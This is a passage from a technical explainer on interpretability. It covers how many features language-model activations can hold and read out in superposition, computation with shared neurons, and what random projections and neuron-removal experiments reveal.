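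3. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. If these k features are active at full strength, the total interference exceeds ε, which contradicts the assumption that the readout works on every active set.

The proof requires more than 5k³/ε² features. For k = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is 20 million, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with a million. The eigenvalue argument behind Welch's bound does cover it, and it also gives a definite number. For any probe, the 100 largest interferences must sum to less than 0.5 in absolute value, which limits the sum of squares in that row, apart from the diagonal entry, to about 25. The diagonal entries are above 0.5. The rank of the table is at least the squared sum of its diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries, which comes to at least

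(0.5m)²/(m(0.25 + 25)) ≈ 9,900.

Therefore, in 4,096 dimensions, no choice of representation and probe vectors can keep the error below 0.5 for every set of 100 active features. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 64 active features at this width, and the Reed–Solomon construction achieves 10.

Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to each probe doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound, up to constants, when features are either on or off and each probe only has to detect whether its feature is on. An increasing function preserves order, so if a probe's output separates inputs with the feature from those without it, the inner product already separates them. The bound doesn't apply to decoders with several layers.

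### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Linear readout requires each feature's representation vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors, but not to their representation vectors. Suppose the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read both features without interference, because each has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's.

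Garg and colleagues show how extreme this can get. A slightly simplified version of their construction starts with a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one per feature. Adding three times a shared unit vector to each gives the representation vectors, and adding three times a different shared unit vector gives the probe vectors. If the two shared vectors are perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors, the readouts don't change. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a similarity of only 0.1.

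Such arrangements make the readout more sensitive to noise. The probe vectors in this example are √10 times as long as before, so noise that is equal in all directions has 3.2 times the effect. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length 1 and the error is very small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

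The average similarity of 0.27 between GPT-2's token embeddings needn't interfere with linear readout if it comes from a shared direction, since probe vectors can be perpendicular to that direction. Sparse autoencoders also have two vectors for each latent, one that detects it and one that writes it into the reconstruction. Garg and colleagues compare these to probe and representation vectors, so neither has to be the feature's only true direction.

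### Typical inputs

A worst-case guarantee has to cover combinations of features that no text would produce. With random signs in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 features out of a million that overlap most with a given probe would produce a total interference of about 6.2. If the active features are unrelated to the overlaps, positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Each overlap has a variance of 1/d, and the k variances add up to k/d, so the typical interference is √(k/d), or 0.16, as mentioned earlier. This calculation assumes that all active features have strength 1 and that the directions are random and independent of which features are active together.

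An interference of 0.16 produces many false positives, even with a signal of 1, because almost a million features are inactive. Suppose the reader counts a feature as active if its readout is above 0.5. For an inactive feature, this threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and a normally distributed readout exceeds it with a probability of 0.00069. On a typical input, the reader would therefore count about 690 inactive features as active, in addition to nearly all of the 100 active ones.

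A tail bound gives the width that suppresses these false alarms. The probability that the interference exceeds 0.5 is at most exp(−0.25d/(2k)). Multiplying by m gives an upper limit on the expected number of false alarms, which falls to one when

d = 2k ln(m)/0.25 ≈ 11,000.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a general version of this result. For any fixed active set and random directions, the probability that any of the m readouts is off by more than ε is at most δ if

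d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With ε = 0.5 and a failure probability δ of 1%, the formula requires about 15,300 dimensions. This requirement is larger because the formula also covers negative errors and keeps the chance of any failure low. Vompa tested a normal approximation to the failure rate in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, and found it accurate when failures were rare.

The figure of 11,000 also depends on placing the threshold halfway between 0 and 1. Vompa points out that inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so there are far more chances for false positives than for false negatives. In 4,096 dimensions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the expected number of false positives from 690 to about four, but means missing about three of the 100 active features. With the best threshold, 0.63, about 6,900 dimensions are enough for the tail bound to limit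 the expected number of each kind of error to one.

The table compares the dimensions that different readers need for a million features with 100 active.

| Reader | Must succeed on | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Every active set | 201 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Typical active sets | 1,300 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Every active set | 2,900 |
| Linear readout, threshold 0.63 | Typical active sets | 6,900 |
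| Linear readout, threshold 0.5 | Typical active sets | 11,000 |
| Linear readout, error below 0.5 | Every active set | Between 9,900 and 161,000 |

How well linear readouts perform also depends on the measure of success. If the features are independent and equally common, the best linear readouts in 4,096 dimensions explain on average only d/m, or 0.4%, of a feature's variance. Yet applying a threshold of 0.7 to the same kind of readout identifies about 97 of the 100 active features.

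### An informal estimate and its logarithm

One informal estimate of how many features can be active at once used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It took √(8 ln(m)/d) as the typical overlap between two features, multiplied this by √k for k active features, and required the result to be less than 1. The condition is then

k < d/(8 ln m),

which allows 37 active features for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

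A reader objected that the typical overlap between random unit vectors is only 1/√d, which would change the condition to k < d. The estimate's author conceded that the lemma gives a worst case and that the typical case might be quite different. Another reader noticed that with 100 features in 100 dimensions, the formula allows fewer than three to be active at once, while perpendicular directions would allow all 100.

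The objection about the typical overlap is correct, but k < d is too weak a condition. It only makes the signal larger than the typical interference on one readout, so a million features would still produce a very large number of false alarms. Requiring all the inactive features to stay below a threshold of 0.5 gives d = 2k ln(m)/0.25, or k = d/(8 ln m). The original formula is right for this purpose, though its derivation is wrong. The logarithm comes from the number of inactive features that could cause a false alarm, and the 8 comes from the threshold. The formula fails for 100 features in 100 dimensions because it assumes random directions.

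According to the same estimate, superposition makes features more like yes-or-no values, because interference hides small differences in strength. With the corrected interference of 0.16, a linear readout can distinguish only about six levels between 0 and 1. The earlier bit counts for sparse codes were based on 16 levels (4 bits) per active feature. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, a linear readout couldn't extract all of those bits, although ℓ1 minimisation could.

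### Correlated features

The features of real text are not independent, and training can adapt their directions to how they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models tended to represent correlated features along perpendicular directions. With less room, the models gave these features positive overlaps, and with still less, they merged them. Features that rarely occurred together tended to get negative overlaps, which cause interference that a ReLU can remove.

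In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of correlations in real text by training small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occurred together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". This interference is usually helpful, because "Christmas" is more likely to appear when "December" does. The directions for the months formed a circle, and those for words with related meanings formed clusters, as researchers have also observed in language models.

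Such arrangements were more common when the compressed vector was short or when training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain the penalty's effect by comparing the sums of squared weights that two solutions need. If the model keeps every word's direction at full length and filters out interference with a ReLU, the sum is about 10,000, one for each word. If it reconstructs the words from their main patterns of co-occurrence, the sum is only the width of the compressed vector, which was 1,000 in one of their models. Language models are often trained with a similar penalty, but the resemblance between the geometries doesn't prove that they have the same cause.

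Correlation makes the formula √(k/d) unreliable in both directions. Related features that are active together can produce much more interference than random directions would, but much of it falls on features that are likely to be present anyway. The interference becomes a problem with unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", where a reader can't rely on the usual associations and has to separate the features.

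### Which case applies to trained models

The worst-case bound is probably too strict for trained models, since they only have to handle the feature combinations that occur in text. Whether typical inputs stay within the limits depends mainly on k, the number of active features, which nobody has measured independently of an autoencoder's settings. With random directions and equal strengths, accurate linear readout of a million features from 4,096 dimensions allows 37 active features at a threshold of 0.5 and about 60 at the best threshold. The autoencoders for Llama-3-8B described earlier used between 80 and 320 active latents, which would be too many for linear readout but within the range of ℓ1 minimisation.

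A single layer doesn't have to read a million features, because it can apply only as many linear probes as it has neurons, as Garg and colleagues note. An MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.5, testing for one feature per unit would give about 10 false alarms, compared with 690 when testing for a million.

Unequal strengths can make the interference much worse. One feature of strength 10 adds as much typical interference to the other readouts as 100 features of strength 1. Matching pursuit, a simple non-linear decoder, reduces this interference by finding the feature with the strongest readout, subtracting its contribution from the vector and repeating. It also helps when all strengths are equal. Once it has correctly removed 50 of 100 active features, the typical interference in 4,096 dimensions falls from 0.16 to 0.11, and the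 expected number of false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 from 690 to three.

Vompa compared this approach with a standard autoencoder, which computes all its latents in one step, on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, allowing each up to 32 active latents. Replacing the activations with the standard autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for the matching-pursuit autoencoder. But another iterative method, which adjusts all the strengths together, raised the loss by 0.098 after four steps and by 0.132 after sixteen. Vompa attributes the success of matching pursuit to a few very large strengths in the model's activations. The experiment suggests that one-step readouts miss usable information, but it doesn't show that the model packs its features too densely for linear readout in general.

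A transformer could also decode its features over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse-recovery algorithms of this kind, but says it is unknown how much language models use them. This would use layers that the model also needs for other computation, so features that a layer can read in one step have an advantage even if the vector has room for many more features.

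## Computing on features that share dimensions

An activation vector can store many more features than a layer can compute with. A probe can read a stored feature once if the interference is small enough. A layer also has to apply a function to the approximate values it reads, then write the results into a vector that the next layer will read with new interference. If the layers add errors and never remove them, the errors build up until the signal is unreadable. The weights must also specify which new features to compute, which takes bits even when the vector has plenty of room for the features' directions.

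### Many ANDs from few neurons

A simple task of this kind is computing an AND. To recall facts about Michael Jordan, a model has to detect that the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan, since neither is enough alone. If each feature is 0 or 1, one neuron can compute the AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a harder task called universal AND. The input has m features, of which at most k are active, and the layer must make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so one neuron per pair would take far more neurons than a real layer has. Their construction shares neurons between pairs:

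1. Connect each feature, with weight 1, to a random subset of the neurons.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that its output is positive only if at least two of its features are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

Suppose the layer has 4,096 neurons and each feature connects to each neuron with probability 1/16. Each feature then connects to about 256 neurons, two features share about 16, and three share about one. The table gives the average readouts when features A, B and C are active and D and E are not.

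| AND | Correct value | Average readout | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.06 | Shared neurons that also connect to C |
| A and D | 0 | 0.13 | Shared neurons that also connect to B or C |
| D and E | 0 | 0.01 | Shared neurons that also connect to two of A, B and C |

With a threshold of 0.5, the layer computes 122 ANDs per neuron. It makes some mistakes because some pairs happen to share very few neurons or overlap heavily with a third feature. By a rough calculation, four or five of the 499,500 readouts would wrongly exceed 0.5 on a typical input.

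To rule out such mistakes, the proof uses a width of order (log m)⁸/ε², where the tolerance ε is the largest error in a readout. This width grows very slowly with m but is already large for modest m. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and ε = 0.5, it is 21 million neurons for 1,000 features, about 40 times what using one neuron per pair of features would take. With the same values, the construction needs fewer neurons than one per pair only above about 30,000 features.

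### Overlapping inputs and random weights

So far, each input feature has had its own coordinate. If the features overlap, as in the residual stream, a neuron adds up the interference from the readouts of all the features connected to it. With 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and three of them active, a single readout has a typical error of 0.027. For a neuron connected to 625 features, the error is typically 25 times as large, or 0.68, which is close to the signal of 1. By this estimate, the width has to grow roughly as m^(2/3). *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives the same exponent in its abstract, although one of its theorems gives √m.

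A layer with random weights also makes the ANDs readable. For each pair of features, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of the rest. If only one feature is active, the two groups' outputs cancel on average. If both are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group has larger outputs. With 4,096 neurons and two active features, the typical error is about 0.07 when the correct readout is 1.

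Nobody trained such a layer to compute ANDs, so a successful probe for a combination of features is weak evidence that a model uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for an earlier finding that probes could read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. (An XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is.)

### Removing errors between layers

When several layers of ANDs follow one another, each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. Features that can only be 0 or 1 allow a remedy, because rounding removes small errors. For example,

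ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

is 0 for any x up to 0.25 and 1 for any x from 0.75. Rounding every feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which defeats the purpose of sharing them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of d shared neurons can reduce the interference on up to about d^1.5 features at once, if the interference is small to begin with.

The construction alternates these correction layers with AND layers. The resulting network can emulate a Boolean circuit with m gates per layer and a depth that is any polynomial in m. It needs a width of m^(2/3)k², apart from logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and the unknown constants, a width of 4,096 allows 262,144 features when one is active at a time, about 33,000 when two are active, and 4,096 when four are active. At four, the construction is no better than giving each feature its own dimension. It therefore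 guarantees nothing useful for an activation with 100 active features, although a better construction might.

Hänni and colleagues cite plateaus in GPT-2 Small as weak evidence that trained models correct errors. These plateaus are similar to the stable regions described earlier.

### Bounds for a chosen list of ANDs

Universal AND leaves the choice of useful pairs to whoever reads the layer, but a layer inside a model has to compute particular combinations and pass them on. Adler and Shavit (2024) study this second problem in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their network must compute a specified list of m′ ANDs, and both its inputs and its outputs share dimensions.

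In the simplest case, where each feature appears in only a few ANDs, their construction works as follows:

1. Estimate each input feature from the compressed vector by averaging the coordinates assigned to it.
2. Assign a random set of neurons to each AND in the list, and add both of its inputs to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave these neurons active only if both inputs are on, apart from interference.
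3. Average over each set, compress the results into a new vector, and round its coordinates to remove the remaining noise.

The full lists of features appear only during construction. Multiplying the matrices in advance leaves square matrices with one row per neuron, so the finished network has no separate coordinate for each feature. Features that appear in more than m′^(1/4) of the ANDs need different methods because their sets of neurons would overlap too much.

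For inputs with two active features, the construction needs on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons in a fixed number of layers, though the paper's abstract gives the slightly lower √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit also prove that any network of this shape needs at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons if each parameter takes a constant number of bits, so n neurons per layer can compute at most order n²/log n ANDs. With natural logarithms and constants of 1, the construction computes about 120,000 ANDs at a width of 4,096, and the upper limit is about 2 million.

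The two bounds are close only when few features are active. For k active features, the construction needs more neurons by a factor of order k2ᵏ log m. Even without the logarithm, this factor is 10,240 for ten active features, so we can't use the construction to estimate what a layer can do with 100. The upper limit still applies, since a network that handles 100 active features must also handle two.

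Sparsity appears to be necessary here. Adler and Shavit report that computing these ANDs without it in a single layer, with even slightly fewer neurons than ANDs, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture is a standard assumption about how fast any algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a list of vectors.

### The counting argument

The upper limit comes from counting functions. If a network's parameters take up B bits, they have at most 2ᴮ possible settings, so the architecture can implement at most 2ᴮ different functions. If there are more than 2ᴮ lists of ANDs it might have to compute, no parameter setting can compute some of those lists.

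Adler and Shavit present the argument as a message between two people. Alice encodes her message as a choice of function and sends Bob the parameters of a network that computes it. Bob runs the network on every possible input, identifies the function and recovers the message. The parameters must therefore have at least as many bits as the message. The argument holds for any activation functions and any connections between neurons.

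The argument also works for networks that make mistakes. If the network may be wrong on 10% of inputs, Alice uses only functions that differ from each other on more than 20% of inputs, and Bob picks the one closest to what he observes. Alice then has fewer functions to choose from, but their number grows at the same rate.

With a million features there are 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so specifying one pair takes 38.9 bits. A matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 268 million bits, so it can specify at most 6.9 million ANDs. The table applies the same calculation to larger parts of Llama-3.1-8B. Each MLP layer in the model has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, two that expand the vector and one that maps it back.

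| Weights | Bits | ANDs in a fixed order | ANDs in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 268 million | 6.9 million | 16 million |
| One MLP layer | 2.8 billion | 73 million | 220 million |
| Whole model | 128 billion | 3.3 billion | 21 billion |

The last column suits a trained model better, because it doesn't matter which direction represents which AND as long as later layers match. An unordered list takes fewer bits, so the limit is higher. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds rely on a fixed order and may overstate the constraint.

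If a model works equally well with 4-bit weights, the fixed-order limits fall to a quarter of these values. Most features in a language model are probably more complicated than an AND of two others, so each would take more bits to specify, which would also lower the limits.

The counting argument applies to functions that training has to choose independently of each other, not to functions that follow from a common rule. For example, a random layer makes a huge number of ANDs readable, even though a short program with a random seed could generate all its weights. This is possible because the probe vector specifies which AND to read. If a later layer is to use a particular AND, its own weights have to select it.

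### Whole circuits in superposition

*Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from single ANDs to small neural networks, or circuits, that share one large network. It argues that the number of circuits that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons. This conclusion agrees with the counting argument, but the post's error calculation for networks with several layers was wrong.

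*Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the construction. Suppose there are T circuits with w neurons per layer each, the large network has d neurons per layer, and at most k circuits are active at once. The large network holds several copies of each circuit neuron, and a readout averages over them. No two circuit neurons share more than one neuron of the large network, which limits how much one active circuit can disturb another.

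The largest error appears only from the second layer onwards. In the first layer, active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones. The inactive circuits' weights are still part of the large network, so the next layer processes these signals and returns them to the active circuits as noise. The amount of noise depends on T, the total number of circuits in the network, and not just on the number that are active.

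Without a safeguard, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Tw/d). With 12,000 circuits of four neurons and a width of 4,096, that is a factor of 3.4 per layer, or more than 200,000 over ten layers. The remedy is to make inactive circuits robust to small inputs. A neuron used only by inactive circuits then outputs zero and passes on no noise. The remaining error stays below the signal on every input if T is less than about

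d²/(k²w² log T).

The table compares this limit with e^(d/(8kw))/w, the post's formula for merely storing the circuits' activations. Its values are for a width of 4,096, circuits of four neurons and constants of 1.

| Active circuits | Stored | Computed in superposition | Computed with separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵⁵ | 92,000 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 12,000 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 91,000 | 1,400 | 1,024 |

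With ten active circuits, superposition offers little advantage over giving each circuit its own neurons. The limit is less strict if errors only have to be small on average. Then k² becomes k and the logarithm disappears, which would allow about 105,000 circuits with ten active.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected framework with hand-coded weights, using circuits that rotate two-dimensional features. The framework worked when T(w/d)² was below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, w is the number of neurons per circuit, and d is the network's width. At a width of 4,096 and with four neurons per circuit, this threshold would allow about 4,200 circuits, four times as many as would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. In networks small enough to run on a laptop, the threshold left little room for superposition.

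### Tests on trained networks

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A toy model by Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to be a case where training did. It had 50 neurons and learned to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the others has an average squared error of 0.083, whereas the trained network reached about 0.06.

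*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the improvement to a side effect of the model's residual connection, which passed the inputs through overlapping directions and in effect added a small mixture of the other inputs to each target. The 50 neurons could reduce the error by approximating this mixture. Three findings support this explanation. Networks trained without the mixture did no better than 0.083, a stronger mixture improved the result up to a point, and a network trained with the mixture lost its advantage as soon as training continued without the mixture. The researchers hadn't fully worked out the mechanism, but the evidence against the original interpretation is strong.

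Squared error may have been the wrong training objective, since a network can reach an acceptable solution by computing half the functions well and ignoring the rest. A later informal experiment removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each, with overlap between the sets. This is better evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the sets resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Adler and Shavit also cite later work in which small networks trained by gradient descent developed the sets of neurons for each output that Adler and Shavit describe.

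The new toy model has only one layer of neurons, so it doesn't have to control the noise that *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts from the second layer on. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies universal AND in a trained one-layer network, has the same limitation. Its trainable readout also adds weights of its own, so restricting the number of neurons doesn't test the limit on parameters.

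### From available directions to concepts in use

Llama-3.1-8B's weights could specify at most 21 billion ANDs, so the model can't have an independently learned use for each of the 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions that fit into its residual stream. The number of directions it can use this way can grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which for a square matrix is the square of the width, but not exponentially with width.

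The bound still allows far more concepts than dimensions. The example of a million features is well within the limit for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Hänni and colleagues recommend autoencoder dictionaries that grow with the square of the width, or about 17 million latents for this model. The dictionaries of 131,072 latents described earlier are less than 1% of that size. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and the constructions that come near it work only when a handful of features are active.

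Concepts that a model builds from parts are an exception. With one set of directions for a million first names and another for a million surnames, a model could represent a trillion full names without storing a separate rule for each. If every full name counted as a feature, the model would use far more features than it has parameters, but it would have learned only the two million first names and surnames separately.

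## What randomly projecting activations can reveal

Researchers sometimes use random projections to find out how a trained model arranges information. They record activation vectors for labelled texts, multiply each vector of 4,096 numbers by the same random matrix to get 256 numbers, and train a linear probe on the result. If the probe still predicts the labels of new texts, it is tempting to conclude that the information must be spread densely through the vector, because a fact stored in a few neurons wouldn't survive the loss of 94% of the dimensions. (Studies of this kind call any single coordinate of an activation vector a neuron.)

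This inference is wrong because a random projection mixes neurons rather than discarding them. Each of the 256 outputs is a weighted sum of all 4,096 inputs, so even a signal confined to a single neuron reaches every output.

### Rotation invariance

Let R be a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, and let Q be any rotation of the activation space. Each row of R is a Gaussian vector with no preferred direction, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution. RQ therefore has the same distribution as R, and

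R(Qh) = (RQ)h

has the same distribution as Rh. This is true for a whole dataset at once.

Suppose a signal sits in one neuron, and Q is the Hadamard matrix that spreads it equally over all 4,096. The projected data have the same distribution with and without this rotation, so any probe, linear or not, is equally likely to reach a given accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether the signal is in one neuron or spread over all of them.

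Matrices of random signs have this property only approximately, and matrices that are mostly zeros can lack it altogether. For example, a matrix with one nonzero entry in each row just selects neurons.

### A signal of 12 standard deviations

Suppose the average activations for singular and plural subjects differ along one direction by 12 standard deviations of the noise, and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all 4,096 directions. The best probe on the full vector puts its threshold halfway between the averages, six standard deviations from each, and misclassifies about one activation in a billion.

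Projecting any given direction onto a random 256-dimensional subspace keeps on average 256/4,096, or 1/16, of its squared length, and so about a quarter of its length. The noise in each direction within the subspace is as strong as before. The separation therefore falls from 12 standard deviations to about 3, and the best linear probe is 93% accurate. The choice of random matrix matters little, since 95% of matrices give a separation between 2.7 and 3.3 standard deviations.

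By contrast, keeping 256 randomly chosen neurons has a 94% chance of losing a signal that is in one neuron, and the probe then does no better than random guessing. The table shows how accuracy depends on the number of neurons that share the signal equally.

| Neurons sharing the signal | Accuracy, random projection | Average accuracy, random neurons | Chance of losing the whole signal with random neurons |
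|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 53% | 94% |
| 16 | 93% | 79% | 36% |
| 256 | 93% | 93% | Almost zero |
| 4,096 | 93% | 93% | Zero |

Selecting neurons can thus reveal that a signal is concentrated, but at this size it can't distinguish a signal in 256 neurons from one in all 4,096.

Linear probes would do badly in the projection experiment if the vector were densely packed with independent information. Suppose a vector encodes 4,096 independent yes-or-no features of equal strength along perpendicular directions. A probe on the full vector reads each feature perfectly. After projection to 256 dimensions, the other 4,095 features act as noise, and the best linear probe for any one feature is right only about 60% of the time.

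### Margin, noise spectrum and effective rank

The experiment measures how strong the signal is compared with the other variation in the vector. When the noise is equal in all directions, randomly projecting from d to r dimensions multiplies the separation between the classes by about √(r/d). Good accuracy at small r then means that the classes were separated by a large margin before the projection.

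With unequal noise, the result also depends on the noise spectrum, meaning how the noise variance is divided among directions. Suppose that 100 directions perpendicular to the signal have extremely strong noise. A probe on the full vector can ignore them without losing accuracy. After the projection, a probe has to give up 100 of the 256 dimensions to avoid that noise, which reduces the separation to 2.4 and the accuracy to 88%. With 256 or more such directions, the probe would do little better than guessing.

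Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines directions that separate true statements from false ones. At layer 25, such a direction accounted for between 0.5% and 29% of the variance, depending on the task. The perpendicular direction with the most variance accounted for 27% on average. In the example with equal noise, any direction perpendicular to the signal would account for about 0.02%.

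Effective rank, the number of dimensions that the activations substantially occupy, matters too. If the activations span only 100 dimensions, a random projection to 256 is almost certain to be reversible on them. A linear probe can then do as well on the projected activations as on the original ones, however small the margin.

Rotations change none of these quantities. Marshall and Kirchner used random projections to study the spectrum of an image network. They fed it pictures of a moving dot, projected each layer's activations onto three random directions, and measured the roughness of the resulting curves. According to their formula, the average roughness depends only on the eigenvalues. The curves were jagged in early layers and smoother in later ones, where the eigenvalues decayed faster.

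In models that match images with text, which dimensions are removed can matter more than how many. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) reports that removing directions identified as noise didn't affect accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Removing the same number of random directions generally reduced accuracy, although one model improved slightly.

### When a projection preserves the margin

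A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument guarantees that a projection keeps two classes separable. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, give each point x a label y of 1 or −1. The points have a normalised margin γ if some direction u satisfies

y⟨u, x⟩/(‖u‖‖x‖) ≥ γ

for all of them. If N points have margin γ, a Gaussian projection to r dimensions leaves a margin of at least γ − 2ε/(1 − ε), with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

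r > 12 ln(6N/δ)/(3ε² − 2ε³).

The tolerance ε is a relative error in squared lengths. The proof projects u along with the points and shows that Ru still separates them. For any one point, the probability that its angle to u changes too much is at most 6exp(−r(3ε² − 2ε³)/12). By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of the N points is at most N times this bound.

The margin must be divided by the length of x. Take four points at (±1, 1) and (±1, −1), with the upper two in one class and the lower two in the other. Projecting them onto a random line keeps the classes separate half the time. Moving the points out to (±10, 1) and (±10, −1) leaves the distance between the classes unchanged, but the chance of keeping them separate falls to 6%. The normalised margin also falls, so the theorem now guarantees little. Projecting onto two random dimensions would keep the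 classes separate in either case, because the points span only two dimensions.

The guarantee covers the N sampled points but not every input the model might receive. The required r grows without limit as N does. A better proof could not remove this limitation, because any fixed projection from 4,096 to 256 dimensions maps a subspace of at least 3,840 dimensions to zero. The part of u inside that subspace typically has a cosine of 0.97 with u. An input pointing in that direction would be very far from the boundary between the classes before projection, but the projection would map it to zero.

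Such inputs may be rare. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem by Balcan and colleagues (2006) for inputs drawn from a distribution with margin γ. It guarantees a margin of γ/2 on all but a fraction ρ of inputs, with probability 1 − δ, if r is at least of order ln(1/(ρδ))/γ². Requiring no errors would again make r infinite. Claims about unseen texts therefore have to allow for some errors, which researchers can estimate by testing the probe on texts it wasn't trained on.

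The guarantee for sampled points is also weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 points, a margin of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, it requires about 1,800 dimensions to preserve any margin. In the example with 12 standard deviations, the activation vectors have length about 64 and lie about 6 units from the boundary, so a typical point has a margin of only 0.09. Even if every point had that margin, the theorem would require more than 30,000 dimensions, over seven times the original width. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the probe is 93% accurate with 256 dimensions.

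### Neuron removal in earlier language models

Many studies of neuron removal used BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues grouped neurons whose activations were correlated and kept one at random from each group. This removed 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet, a similar model, yet classifiers trained on the remaining neurons did as well on language tasks as classifiers trained on all of them.

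These percentages are less striking given that the study pooled 13 layers of 768 neurons, so 15% of the pool is about 1,500 neurons, or nearly two full layers. Neighbouring layers also share much of their content through the residual stream. The threshold for grouping neurons allowed average correlations as low as 0.3, at which one neuron predicts only 9% of another's variance. The experiment shows that a small fraction of the neurons was enough for the tasks, but not that the removed neurons were copies of the rest.

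Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, split the 768 neurons of BERT's fourth layer into two halves and estimated how much information each carried about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with 2.7 for the whole vector. By these estimates, which are lower bounds, either half carried most of the information in the whole vector.

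A single direction can look redundant when we split the neurons into two halves, even if the vector doesn't contain two separate copies of the signal. If the signal of 12 standard deviations is spread evenly over all neurons, each half has a separation of 8.5 standard deviations, which is enough for almost perfect accuracy.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, found evidence of directions spread over many neurons. They trained a nonlinear probe together with a projection, so the projection could adapt to the task. For BERT, between 4 and 10 dimensions were enough to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, to within five percentage points of the best accuracy. Arbitrary labels took up to 256 dimensions. When the projection could only keep or drop whole neurons, the probe needed more than half of the 768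 neurons. Fewer might be enough, because the search removed neurons one at a time without retraining the probe.

A learned projection of this kind is much more powerful than a random one. In the example with equal noise, one well-chosen dimension preserves the full 12-standard-deviation separation, while one random dimension gives about 53% accuracy.

Training may spread information across neurons. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes a study of word vectors in which neurons specialised for word frequency appeared without dropout, and dropout made the information more redundant. It also cites a comparison in which BERT needed up to 35 neurons to match what fastText, an older word-vector method, achieved with two.

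### Recent tests on text embeddings

Most of the newer experiments use text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector for search or classification. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six embedding models on 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the neurons lowered performance by less than 10%. This is evidence that the information isn't stored in only a handful of neurons, because a signal in one neuron would be lost in half of the removals.

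The number of dimensions needed depends strongly on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two models lost little classification accuracy when their embeddings were cut to eight dimensions, or 0.2% of the original number. If noise were equal in all directions, a yes-or-no probe on eight random dimensions out of 4,096 would need the two classes to be 68 standard deviations apart in the original space to be 93% accurate. The embeddings more plausibly have a low effective rank than such a large separation. Retrieval, which finds the texts most relevant to a query, got steadily worse as dimensions were removed, though the loss at 512 dimensions was only about 1.5 points.

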